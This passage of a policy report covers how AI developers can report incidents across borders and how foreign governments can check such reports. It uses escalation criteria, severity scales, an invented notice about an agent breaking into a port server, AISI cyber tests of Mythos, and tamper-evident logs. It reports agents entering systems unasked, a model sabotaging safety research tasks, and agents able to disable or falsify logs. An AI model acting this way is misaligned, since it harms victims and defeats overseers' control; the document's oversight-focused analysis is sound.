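A foreign reader benefits most from knowing the goal, because it affects how candid the reporter is likely to have been. Wei and Heim conclude from nine American industries that systems with both goals are rare in practice, since the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering what went wrong. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, similarly wants policymakers to tie reporting rules to public policy purposes. A government that mainly wants to protect its hospitals needs network addresses today but can wait for the company's internal emails.

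*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, comes closest to instructions for a developer. It lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The reporting stage has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. That separation helps foreign victims, because a developer can't treat notifying the US government as having notified everyone. The developer could also answer many of a foreign government's questions by sending it the after-action reports and root-cause analyses that Hoefer describes. But the guidance is unfinished, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

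AI incident forms could copy cybersecurity forms by using a shared set of terms for attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA's form now asks for details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. Each technique has a code, such as T1078 for using a valid account, that means the same thing in every country. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, the changes to the form should also make reports more accurate and help analysts decide which to read first.

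A foreign reader also needs some information that these templates don't emphasize. The report should state how confident the company is in each claim. Gomez and colleagues note that researchers who work on incident databases have proposed labels for this, at least for claims about whether an AI caused the harm. The report should also name the other explanations the company considered and say why it rejected them. It should describe which records the company searched, since "we found no other cases" means little if staff looked at one day out of ninety. It should list what the company has withheld and give separate dates for the incident, its discovery and the notice. In the Philadelphia police case, separate dates show that the company was slow mostly in finding the problem.

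### When should other countries get involved?

Telling one affected government is a small step, and a company should take it for almost any real break-in. Calling several governments together takes more effort and needs a higher threshold. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
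3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. Has a recognized kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
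6. Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness others may share?

The possible results are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer help; and "discard". The immediate triggers are modeled on the World Health Organization's short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report after a single case.

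Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which is surprising because the scheme treats weapons assistance as an emergency. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign.

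The immediate triggers address a weakness in current law. California's SB 53 counts stolen model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. But Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the developer who notices the theft usually can't see what the thief does next. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

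"Loss of developer control" needs a tighter definition, though. If it means that an agent did something its developer had tried to prevent, most of the 2026 break-ins qualify, and governments would soon stop responding. If it means that the developer could no longer stop the agent, the Medicare breach probably doesn't qualify and would be an alert at most. In the researchers' own test, a case of an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy counted only as an alert.

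Some harms have no starting date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A cross-border rule that reacts to any such harm would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. The rule would then respond to an abnormal change in the rate of harm. This approach would require companies to count the same things in the same way, which they don't yet do.

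Companies also can't report incidents they can't see. Gomez and Machado mention state-run influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected. An international trigger that depends entirely on company reports would miss such campaigns.

### Is one severity number enough?

A severity scale lets a foreign official decide quickly whether to wake a minister. No agreed scale exists for AI incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each developer to set up its own severity scoring, and leave a common set of scores to future work. Until that exists, companies may give different scores to equally severe incidents.

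The usual objection to a numerical rating is that people will dispute or manipulate it. What happened with the nuclear scale after Fukushima supports this, as does the cheap-talk model, in which a biased sender can convey only a few grades. Thresholds strengthen the incentive to manipulate ratings. If level 4 starts a 24-hour deadline, companies will probably rate many level 4 incidents as level 3. Receiving governments can manipulate ratings too, for instance by inflating one to justify banning a foreign competitor.

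A single scale can also leave out harm that matters. Gomez and colleagues examined the sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at around 6,700 images an hour. On the numerical descriptions they used, the case reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, because the scale had no rule for adding harms together and no proper place for humiliation or distress. They still escalated the case after considering the images as a group, so the result seems to have depended on their judgment as well as the scale.

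Security teams have a partial answer in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. They publish each score with its components, such as whether an attacker needs a password. People still disagree about the scores, but they can see why, and they can recalculate a score if they disagree about one component.

An AI report could do the same with separate ratings for harm so far, possible harm, how far the agent got past its controls, and confidence in the evidence. Each rating should depend on something others can count. DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, uses thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two member states. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is equally clear, but so high that a break-in affecting 10,000 people falls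 far below it. The sender and the receiving government could each assign an overall number and publish both. If the numbers were far apart, other governments would know that the case needs a closer look.

### What can a company hold back?

Withholding some details protects people other than the company. A report that explains an unpatched flaw can help criminals, and a transcript may contain someone's medical details. A government's warning may reveal an informant or a tapped line. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, because keeping them mainly protects the company, but few developers will send their training methods to a foreign ministry.

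Companies also have a legal reason to withhold information, though they seldom say so. A candid report sets out what failed and when engineers knew about it, and Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Fear of a lawsuit doesn't justify hiding a break-in from its victim, but it does give governments a reason to promise that they won't use a prompt notice as evidence against its sender. They could still impose penalties for the incident itself.

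The US Department of Homeland Security has proposed grounds for delaying a cyber incident report, including risks to critical infrastructure, national security, public safety or a police investigation, according to SecurityWeek's *Incident Response*. These grounds are sensible but broad, and a company could claim "national security" for almost any frontier AI incident. Setting a fixed end date for the delay makes them harder to abuse.

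A company can release sensitive details in stages. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI company could similarly tell the maker at once, national cybersecurity teams a few days later, and the public on a date it announces at the start. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file so that readers can later confirm the file hasn't changed.

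Companies can often protect personal data by giving different recipients different details. If an agent copied a clinic's patient records, the company can send the names only to the clinic, which already has them, and give the government the number of patients. Intelligence agencies similarly write a "tearline", a version of a report that leaves out how they learned something. A government could pass on the network addresses used in an attack without revealing how it got them, and the recipient could still search for them.

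The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass a document on:

- Red: only the people who received it.
- Amber: their organization and its clients, where they need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- Green: the wider professional community.
- Clear: anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA gave their practices this label.

The labels are quick to apply and security staff in many countries know them, but they depend on trust and don't override the law. An amber label on OpenAI's email to Services Australia would not necessarily have kept it private after a senator asked for the documents.

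A company can let inspectors examine its most sensitive records without copying them. Microsoft has let governments examine its source code under controlled conditions since 2003, and OpenAI did something similar for the Hugging Face investigators. Inspectors can catch a false claim this way, but their government then has to trust their notes. Inspectors may also need the company's tools to search its records. The October practices encourage developers to work with independent auditors. However, critics already think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organizations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

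A company should say when it withholds something from an incident report. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds confidential legal documents normally has to list them and give its reasons, so that the other side can object. An incident report could include a similar list, giving the type of material withheld, the reason, who may see it and when the company will reconsider. An official still couldn't be sure the list was complete, but an omission would make it a false statement, which would be much harder to explain as an oversight.

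### Who should receive the report, and in what language?

The organization that owns the damaged system needs the report most urgently, because it can save the logs. The national cyber response team and the country's AI authority, if it has one, should get the same message at the same time. Each recipient should be able to see who else has it. When OpenAI wrote to a single inbox in Australia, nobody who read the email could tell that the prime minister's office didn't know.

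Whether the recipient can punish the sender also matters. Wei and Heim describe the American system for reporting aviation safety problems, which the aviation regulator handed to NASA because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA can promise people who report problems anonymity and some protection from liability. An AI company whose network address is in the victim's logs can't be anonymous, but it may speak more freely to a technical team than to a regulator. The company could send the first notice to the technical team and the full report to the regulator, provided that sending one doesn't excuse it from sending the other.

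An unexpected email from abroad that asks an official to open an attachment and call a number looks like a phishing attempt. The company should publish the notice's reference number and a contact phone number on its own website, and the official should call that phone number instead of the one in the email.

Translation can change what a report means. Spanish uses *seguridad* for both safety and security, and Chinese *anquan* also covers both, so a translated form may blur a distinction that the English form depends on. The American practices refer to all AI agents as "super intelligence" agents, so a literal translation of "super intelligence control incident" could suggest that a machine smarter than any human had escaped. A company should describe the event in ordinary words, attach the original, and state which version prevails. It should also give times in UTC so that nobody searches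 the wrong day's logs, which could easily have happened with the Medicare breach.

### An invented notice and its update

GovCIO Media's *A common cyberattack mistake is not reporting quickly enough* says organizations report late because they wait for the perfect time or aren't sure how severe the incident is. A short first notice with a promised update addresses both problems. A planned US rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), although in November the rule was still waiting for White House review. In the example below, the company sends its first notice within a day and uses the same 72-hour interval for the update.

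In an invented example, Tarn Labs, a company in Seattle, discovers that its agent has been inside a server at a port in Uruguay. The company writes in Spanish and English to the national cyber response team, the port office and the transport ministry, and labels the message amber. The subject line is "One of our AI agents broke into a port server". The report gives the incident type as "system compromise", one of three examples of control incidents in a press release by the NSA (2026), along with unsanctioned network activity and the removal of sensitive data.

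| First notice, March 4, 15:00 UTC | Can a skeptical official test it? |
|---|---|
| One of our AI agents broke into the Riomar port office's booking server on March 2 at 09:14 UTC. | Partly. The server's logs should show the entry, but not that an AI made it. |
| It came from the two attached network addresses and used the login "berth-test". | Yes, in the same logs. |
| It left a file named notes-7.txt in the uploads folder. | Yes, in about a minute. |
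| Nobody had told the agent to enter the server. | No. Only the company's records show this. |
| We noticed on March 3 at 16:00 UTC and shut the agent down at 16:20. | Partly. The connections should stop by 16:20. |
| We don't yet know whether it copied personal data. | Perhaps. The port's traffic records may answer the question. |
| A person using a stolen account could have done this, but we think the chance is below 5%. | Not yet. |
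| We are leaving out how the agent got the password, because the method may work elsewhere. We will explain it to your technicians by phone today. | Yes, by calling. |
| Please disable that login and save all logs since February 20. | This is a request, so the official doesn't have to believe anything. |
| We will send an update by March 7 at 15:00 UTC. | Yes, by waiting. |

The port can check the login and the file within hours. Even if a hoaxer planted the file, that would mean someone had broken in, and the port would want to know.

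| Update, March 7, 15:00 UTC | Can a skeptical official test it? |
|---|---|
| Correction: the agent first got in on March 1 at 22:40 UTC. We had searched only one day of records. | Yes, in the server's logs. |
| It copied 212 bookings, 31 of which contain drivers' names and phone numbers. Only the port office has the list. | Yes, if the server records downloads. |
| It changed no bookings. We are highly confident of this. | Yes, by comparing the database with an earlier backup. |
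| We no longer think a person did this. The attached transcript shows every command the agent sent to the server, with only the password method removed. | Largely. The port can match the commands and times with its own logs. |
| We ran the same model against a mock-up of the server 40 times, and it broke in 6 times. | Only by repeating the test or watching a repeat. |
| We searched all 2.1 million transcripts from this series of tests and found no other break-ins in Uruguay. | No, not without access to the company's records. |
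| We are withholding training details as trade secrets and other customers' data for privacy. Your inspectors can read the rest of the transcript at our office from March 15. | Partly. They can read the transcript, but can't be sure this list is complete. |
| We will publish the password method on June 5, or sooner if there is a fix. | Yes, by waiting. |

The correction makes Tarn Labs look careless, which is a reason to believe it, and the port now knows to check an earlier set of logs. A foreign laboratory can also use the test results to predict what it would see. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, the laboratory would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one break-in in ten attempts.

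The official would probably most like to check the claim about the search of 2.1 million transcripts, because it concerns break-ins that people in Uruguay may not have noticed. Uruguay also has less evidence of its own for this claim than for any other.

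## Who can check a report for a government that distrusts its author?

No official in Uruguay could search Tarn Labs' 2.1 million transcripts, so the government would have to take the company's word or find someone who could check it. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced much the same choice in three exercises that RAND Europe, a policy research institute, developed with AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members dealing with FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

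The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on whatever risk assessments its developer volunteered, which might have been biased. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had in the first round. Participants wanted their own technical experts and saw public funding and contracts as a way to get more information from developers.

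In the exercises, FlowGPT's developer was a national champion that the state had publicly backed and funded. A government has less power over a company in California, so the exercises may understate the problem. That conclusion calls for some caution, because AISI helped design the exercises and does the kind of testing the officials said they lacked. But German and French agencies had the same difficulty in a real case, with Mythos in the spring.

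### Five kinds of checker

A checker needs access to the evidence and enough skill to understand it. The checker should also be independent of the reporting party and come from a country that the receiving government is willing to trust.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receiving state's own experts | Domestic victims' records, plus whatever the company publishes or sends | Good on domestic systems, often thin on frontier models | No tie to the developer, though their ministers may prefer one answer | Domestic |
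| National AI security institutes | Often the model itself, by agreement with the developer | High in Britain and the US, uneven elsewhere | Public money, but they need developers' cooperation | That of a state with interests of its own |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Models and sometimes internal records, by invitation | High | They need the next invitation too | Mostly American or British |
| Ad hoc expert panels | Whatever the author shares | Very high in one field | Members risk their own reputations, but may have a stake in the subject | Can be mixed |
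| UN scientific panel | Mainly published research | Broad | No developer controls it | Many countries |

A state's own experts can learn a surprising amount from documents. Staff at the AI security center of Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a technical report on the models' abilities, tests and safeguards) with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because those results depend on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use.

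The Norwegians also caught a problem with the presentation. AISI's testing, which the card includes, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had disclosed this result, but under a reassuring headline. A careful reader in Oslo could notice the mismatch without access to the model, though checking the figure itself would have required both the model and AISI's test.

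The national institutes can run such tests. The United States and nine partners, including Britain, France, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of these institutes in 2024. The members test models together and compare methods, but membership doesn't entitle them to a company's model or to another member's confidential results. An institute in Nairobi may therefore know how AISI tests a model but be unable to run the test itself.

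The UN panel has the opposite problem. The General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025 to summarize existing research on non-military AI in a yearly report. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) urges the UN to use the first report to build trusted, shared evidence. Such evidence could help governments agree on what models can generally do. But the panel publishes only once a year and has no right to see anybody's logs, so it can't tell Uruguay what happened in a port last week.

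The right checker also depends on whom the government distrusts. A French official who thinks Anthropic exaggerates to raise money can learn a lot from a test by Britain's AISI, which earns nothing from Anthropic's share price. An official who suspects the US and British governments of acting together can learn much less from that test, and would need a checker from outside both countries.

Chemical weapons inspectors have several laboratories test the same evidence, and a similar procedure might help here. After the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to check its findings. The organization's team collected its own samples and sent them to several of its approved laboratories, which confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The published summary didn't say who had made the chemical, and Russia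 continued to deny responsibility. A company could similarly give the same raw logs to institutes in two countries to analyze separately. If the institutes agreed, a suspicious government would have to believe that both had made the same mistake or told the same lie to reject their conclusion, though both would still be relying on the company for the logs.

### What testers confirmed about Mythos

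AISI could test the model itself while others argued about whether Anthropic's April warning was hype. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One kind is capture-the-flag challenges, where the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in a row.

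AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to scout and fully take over. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. So the result could easily have embarrassed Anthropic, and an official could learn something from the model's success.

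The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office network, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also cautioned that the model's successes came on networks that had no active defenders, lacked common defensive software, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access and told to attack, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

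This partly answers ANSSI's Vincent Strubel, who thought a human still had to run an attack as a whole. AISI's staff chose the target and gave the model initial access, but the model ran the rest of the attack without them.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, chance alone would put the newer version ahead by this much on The Last Ones almost one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good at it. No model had finished Cooling Tower before, so that result is further evidence that the newer version is better.

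In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

In June, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws in software from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic had claimed together.

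To measure skill at exploiting flaws, Epoch merged about fifteen benchmarks into one scale and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is much less certain than its existence. The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Serious flaws recorded by twenty-one large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may have found more simply because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos.

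Epoch concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Critics such as Bruce Schneier who said that smaller models were just as capable therefore had a better case about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

Epoch also cleared up a confusion that had affected the whole debate. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a stronger one that partners received on April 7. Some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the weaker version, which was about as good. Epoch attributes the success on Cooling Tower to the stronger version, so AISI's first results apparently described the weaker one. Until mid-May, a foreign official who relied on the best independent test available would probably have underestimated the model that American companies were already using. A checker should therefore state which version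 it tested and get the developer to confirm whether anyone else has a different one.

The two reviews aren't fully separate, because Epoch's scale includes AISI's results. It also includes scores that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their own models. Epoch's analysis was therefore more independent than the measurements it used.

### How cryptographers checked Anthropic's lattice papers

Mathematical results are easier to check from abroad because checking them doesn't require access to the model that discovered them. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption on lattice problems that they expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Two widely used American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure. One of the papers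 described a new quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The publication was a warning about a dangerous discovery rather than an accident.

The review started two weeks earlier, on November 16, when Anthropic sent its results to several cryptographers. They and others formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Rumors were already circulating that AI had broken widely used encryption, although there was no public evidence of a practical break (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most work at American universities, and others work in France, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore. None lists an employer in China or Russia.

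Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the theorem as a precise formal statement, then the proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before. Anyone can repeat the check on their own computer, so mathematicians in Beijing and Boston get the same answer without having to trust Anthropic, its government or each other.

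Lean establishes that the proofs are correct, but a reader also has to know that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Martin reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that Anthropic said only AI models had made this comparison. The comparison takes much less work than checking a long proof by hand, and a foreign government with a few good mathematicians could do it.

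A minister also can't learn from Lean how much a theorem matters. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, addressed that question. The attack is asymptotic, meaning that its advantage appears as the problem grows very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(16 log₂ n). At n = 256, the size of each structured piece in the standards, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴, so the new one is useless. At n = 65,536, the old attack takes 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps and the new one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, which is far fewer but still too many to run.

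CIRG estimated that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the weakest versions of the two standards. It expected people to improve the attack soon, and left open whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, because the older systems would be much easier for a quantum computer to break.

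Others then publicly reached similar conclusions. Writing for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told users of the standards in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* to take no immediate action, because a hurried change was riskier than the attack. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

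These reviewers had interests too. NIST wrote the standards, so losing confidence in them would have been awkward. One member of CIRG, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design the schemes behind both standards. A field this specialized probably can't supply a panel of experts with no stake in the answer. But the papers are public, so a cryptographer anywhere could show that CIRG's estimate was wrong, and would become well known for doing so. The reviewers all worked from the same papers, which would be a weakness if the papers were logs selected by a company, but it matters less here because anyone can check them.

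Anthropic also said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any of the main lattice systems, a claim that is harder to check. Lean can confirm a proof, but it can't confirm how hard someone searched before finding nothing. CIRG asked AI developers to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. This would help other governments interpret "we found nothing", although they would still have to trust the developer about the effort.

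Anthropic had published an even more convincing demonstration in July. Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic said at the time that this didn't affect any system in use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published materials let people generate fresh keys for HAWK-256, the smallest version, and test the attack on them. A skeptic could therefore test it on a key that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, so a skeptic would have to rely on the mathematics for those.

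### The discovery that outsiders couldn't examine

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, three US agencies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption "currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies didn't name the algorithms.

The British prime minister's office soon agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and had nothing to do with the lattice papers, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and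 he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

For an official in Brazil, the value of Britain's support depends on whether British cryptographers had the details and repeated the work, which Whitehouse didn't explain. If they did, their agreement is strong evidence, but if they relied on the NSA's word, Britain and the United States count as one source. His confident use of the word "valid" suggests that somebody in Britain had checked, but doesn't prove it.

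Without details, other experts started guessing, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their guesses. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list of discouraged algorithms that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on widely used elliptic curves. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They call a system broken when an attack is faster than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. Soghoian says that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

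Secrecy is easy to defend while the affected encryption is still in use, but it prevents the kind of review that calmed fears about the lattice papers. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had shut down the companies' cryptography research and had proposed rules for any research that continued, including security clearances and a "first look" for the agency at any findings. A Brazilian or Indian cryptographer is unlikely to get an American clearance, so under such rules most foreign governments would have no expert of their own who could see the evidence.

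A skeptical government can test some secret attacks without learning how they work. It creates a new pair of keys, publishes the public key and keeps the private one. It then asks the report's sender to sign a message that only the holder of the private key should be able to sign. If the sender succeeds, it can evidently break that kind of key. Failure would prove less, because the attack might take too many resources to run, or the sender might not want to reveal how strong it is.

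A government can also act without settling the matter. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organizations to keep up with cryptography that is changing faster than they are used to, which is sound advice whichever algorithm turns out to be weak. The NCSC didn't change its timetable for moving to post-quantum encryption, though Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional".

### How foreign testers lose access

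Most foreign testers can access a model only if its developer and the developer's government allow it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

*The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published by Just Security, relays Anthropic's account that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the order. Anthropic responded that the bypass was narrow and that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market. It didn't think this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to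 the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration was cutting off close allies while loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China.

On June 26, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Chatham House reports that the EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but a serious incident could easily begin and end in that time. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign AI institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis, because it weakens the evidence that countries would need to share.

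On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to Britain's AISI, although it had given similar American organizations access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. British officials reportedly saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

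Anthropic hadn't explained its decision when ITPro's article appeared. Four weeks before the release, AISI had published its report on Mythos 5 going beyond the limits of its tests, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic excluded the institute as punishment. The company may equally have worried about American export rules or been in a hurry. The lack of an explanation is itself harmful, because other institutes may now wonder whether they would lose access if they published a critical report.

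A legal right of access would reduce that worry. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Most countries have no similar law. Even the Commission's right might not have helped much in June, when obeying a European request could have meant breaking an American order.

### Logs that reveal tampering

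Some technical tools reduce how much a checker has to trust the company. One is the tamper-evident log, which makes later changes to a record visible. The American practices from October 2026 ask developers to keep logs that resist tampering, and chained hashes are a common way to build them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The log works like this:

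1. When the AI agent takes its first action, the logging software writes an entry and computes its hash.
2. For the second entry, the software joins the first hash to the new text and hashes them together. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it. In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ), where mᵢ is the text of entry i.
3. Every hour, the software sends the latest hash to outsiders who don't answer to the company, such as AI security institutes in two countries. The 64 characters don't reveal what the log contains.
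4. After an incident, an inspector receives the full log, recomputes all the hashes and compares them with the ones the outsiders kept.

Suppose Tarn Labs tried to hide its agent's first visit to the Uruguayan port, at 22:40 on March 1, by deleting the entries for it. Every hash after 22:40 would change. Tarn Labs could recompute its own chain in seconds, but it couldn't change the 23:00 hash that an institute in Montevideo already held, and the inspector would see that the two didn't match. The third step is essential because a company that keeps the only copy of its hashes can rewrite its records at any time.

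If a company can't release the whole log, it can instead arrange the hashes in a tree, where each one combines the two below it, and send the top hash to the outsiders. To prove later that an entry was in a log of a million, the company needs to reveal only that entry and about 20 hashes. The port could see all the commands that affected it and confirm that the company hadn't written them afterwards, without reading anything about other customers.

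Neither version proves that the log was complete, because a chain protects only the entries the software recorded. The chain would still be valid if an agent switched off logging before it broke in, or if the company ran the agent on a second machine with no logging. An agent with administrator access, like OpenAI's in July, could also send the logger false entries, which the chain would then preserve. The logging software should therefore run on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. Even then, the company could change entries before the next hourly hash was sent outside the company.

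To test for missing records, a checker needs a second list that the company didn't make, such as a cloud provider's bills or a network operator's record of connections. The checker can draw 100 connections at random from the operator's list and look for each one in the log. If 3% of the connections were missing from the log, the checker would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a random sample would probably miss a single break-in, so the checker should also look up every connection to the victim's address. Both checks would miss an agent that used a network nobody thought to include.

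### Repeating the behavior in front of a witness

When the dispute is about what a model can do, the company can have the model repeat the behavior while a foreign inspector watches. The company first computes a hash of the model's weights and shows that it matches one recorded at the time of the incident. This would prevent the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview. Both sides then write down how many attempts they will make, what instructions the model will get, how much computing it may use and what counts as success.

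The inspector, not the company, should set up the target network, and should change the names and passwords shortly before the test so that nobody can prepare the model for them. The network has to be sealed off from the internet, unlike the networks in Irregular's and AISI's tests. The two sides should record every attempt and publish all the results, including the failures.

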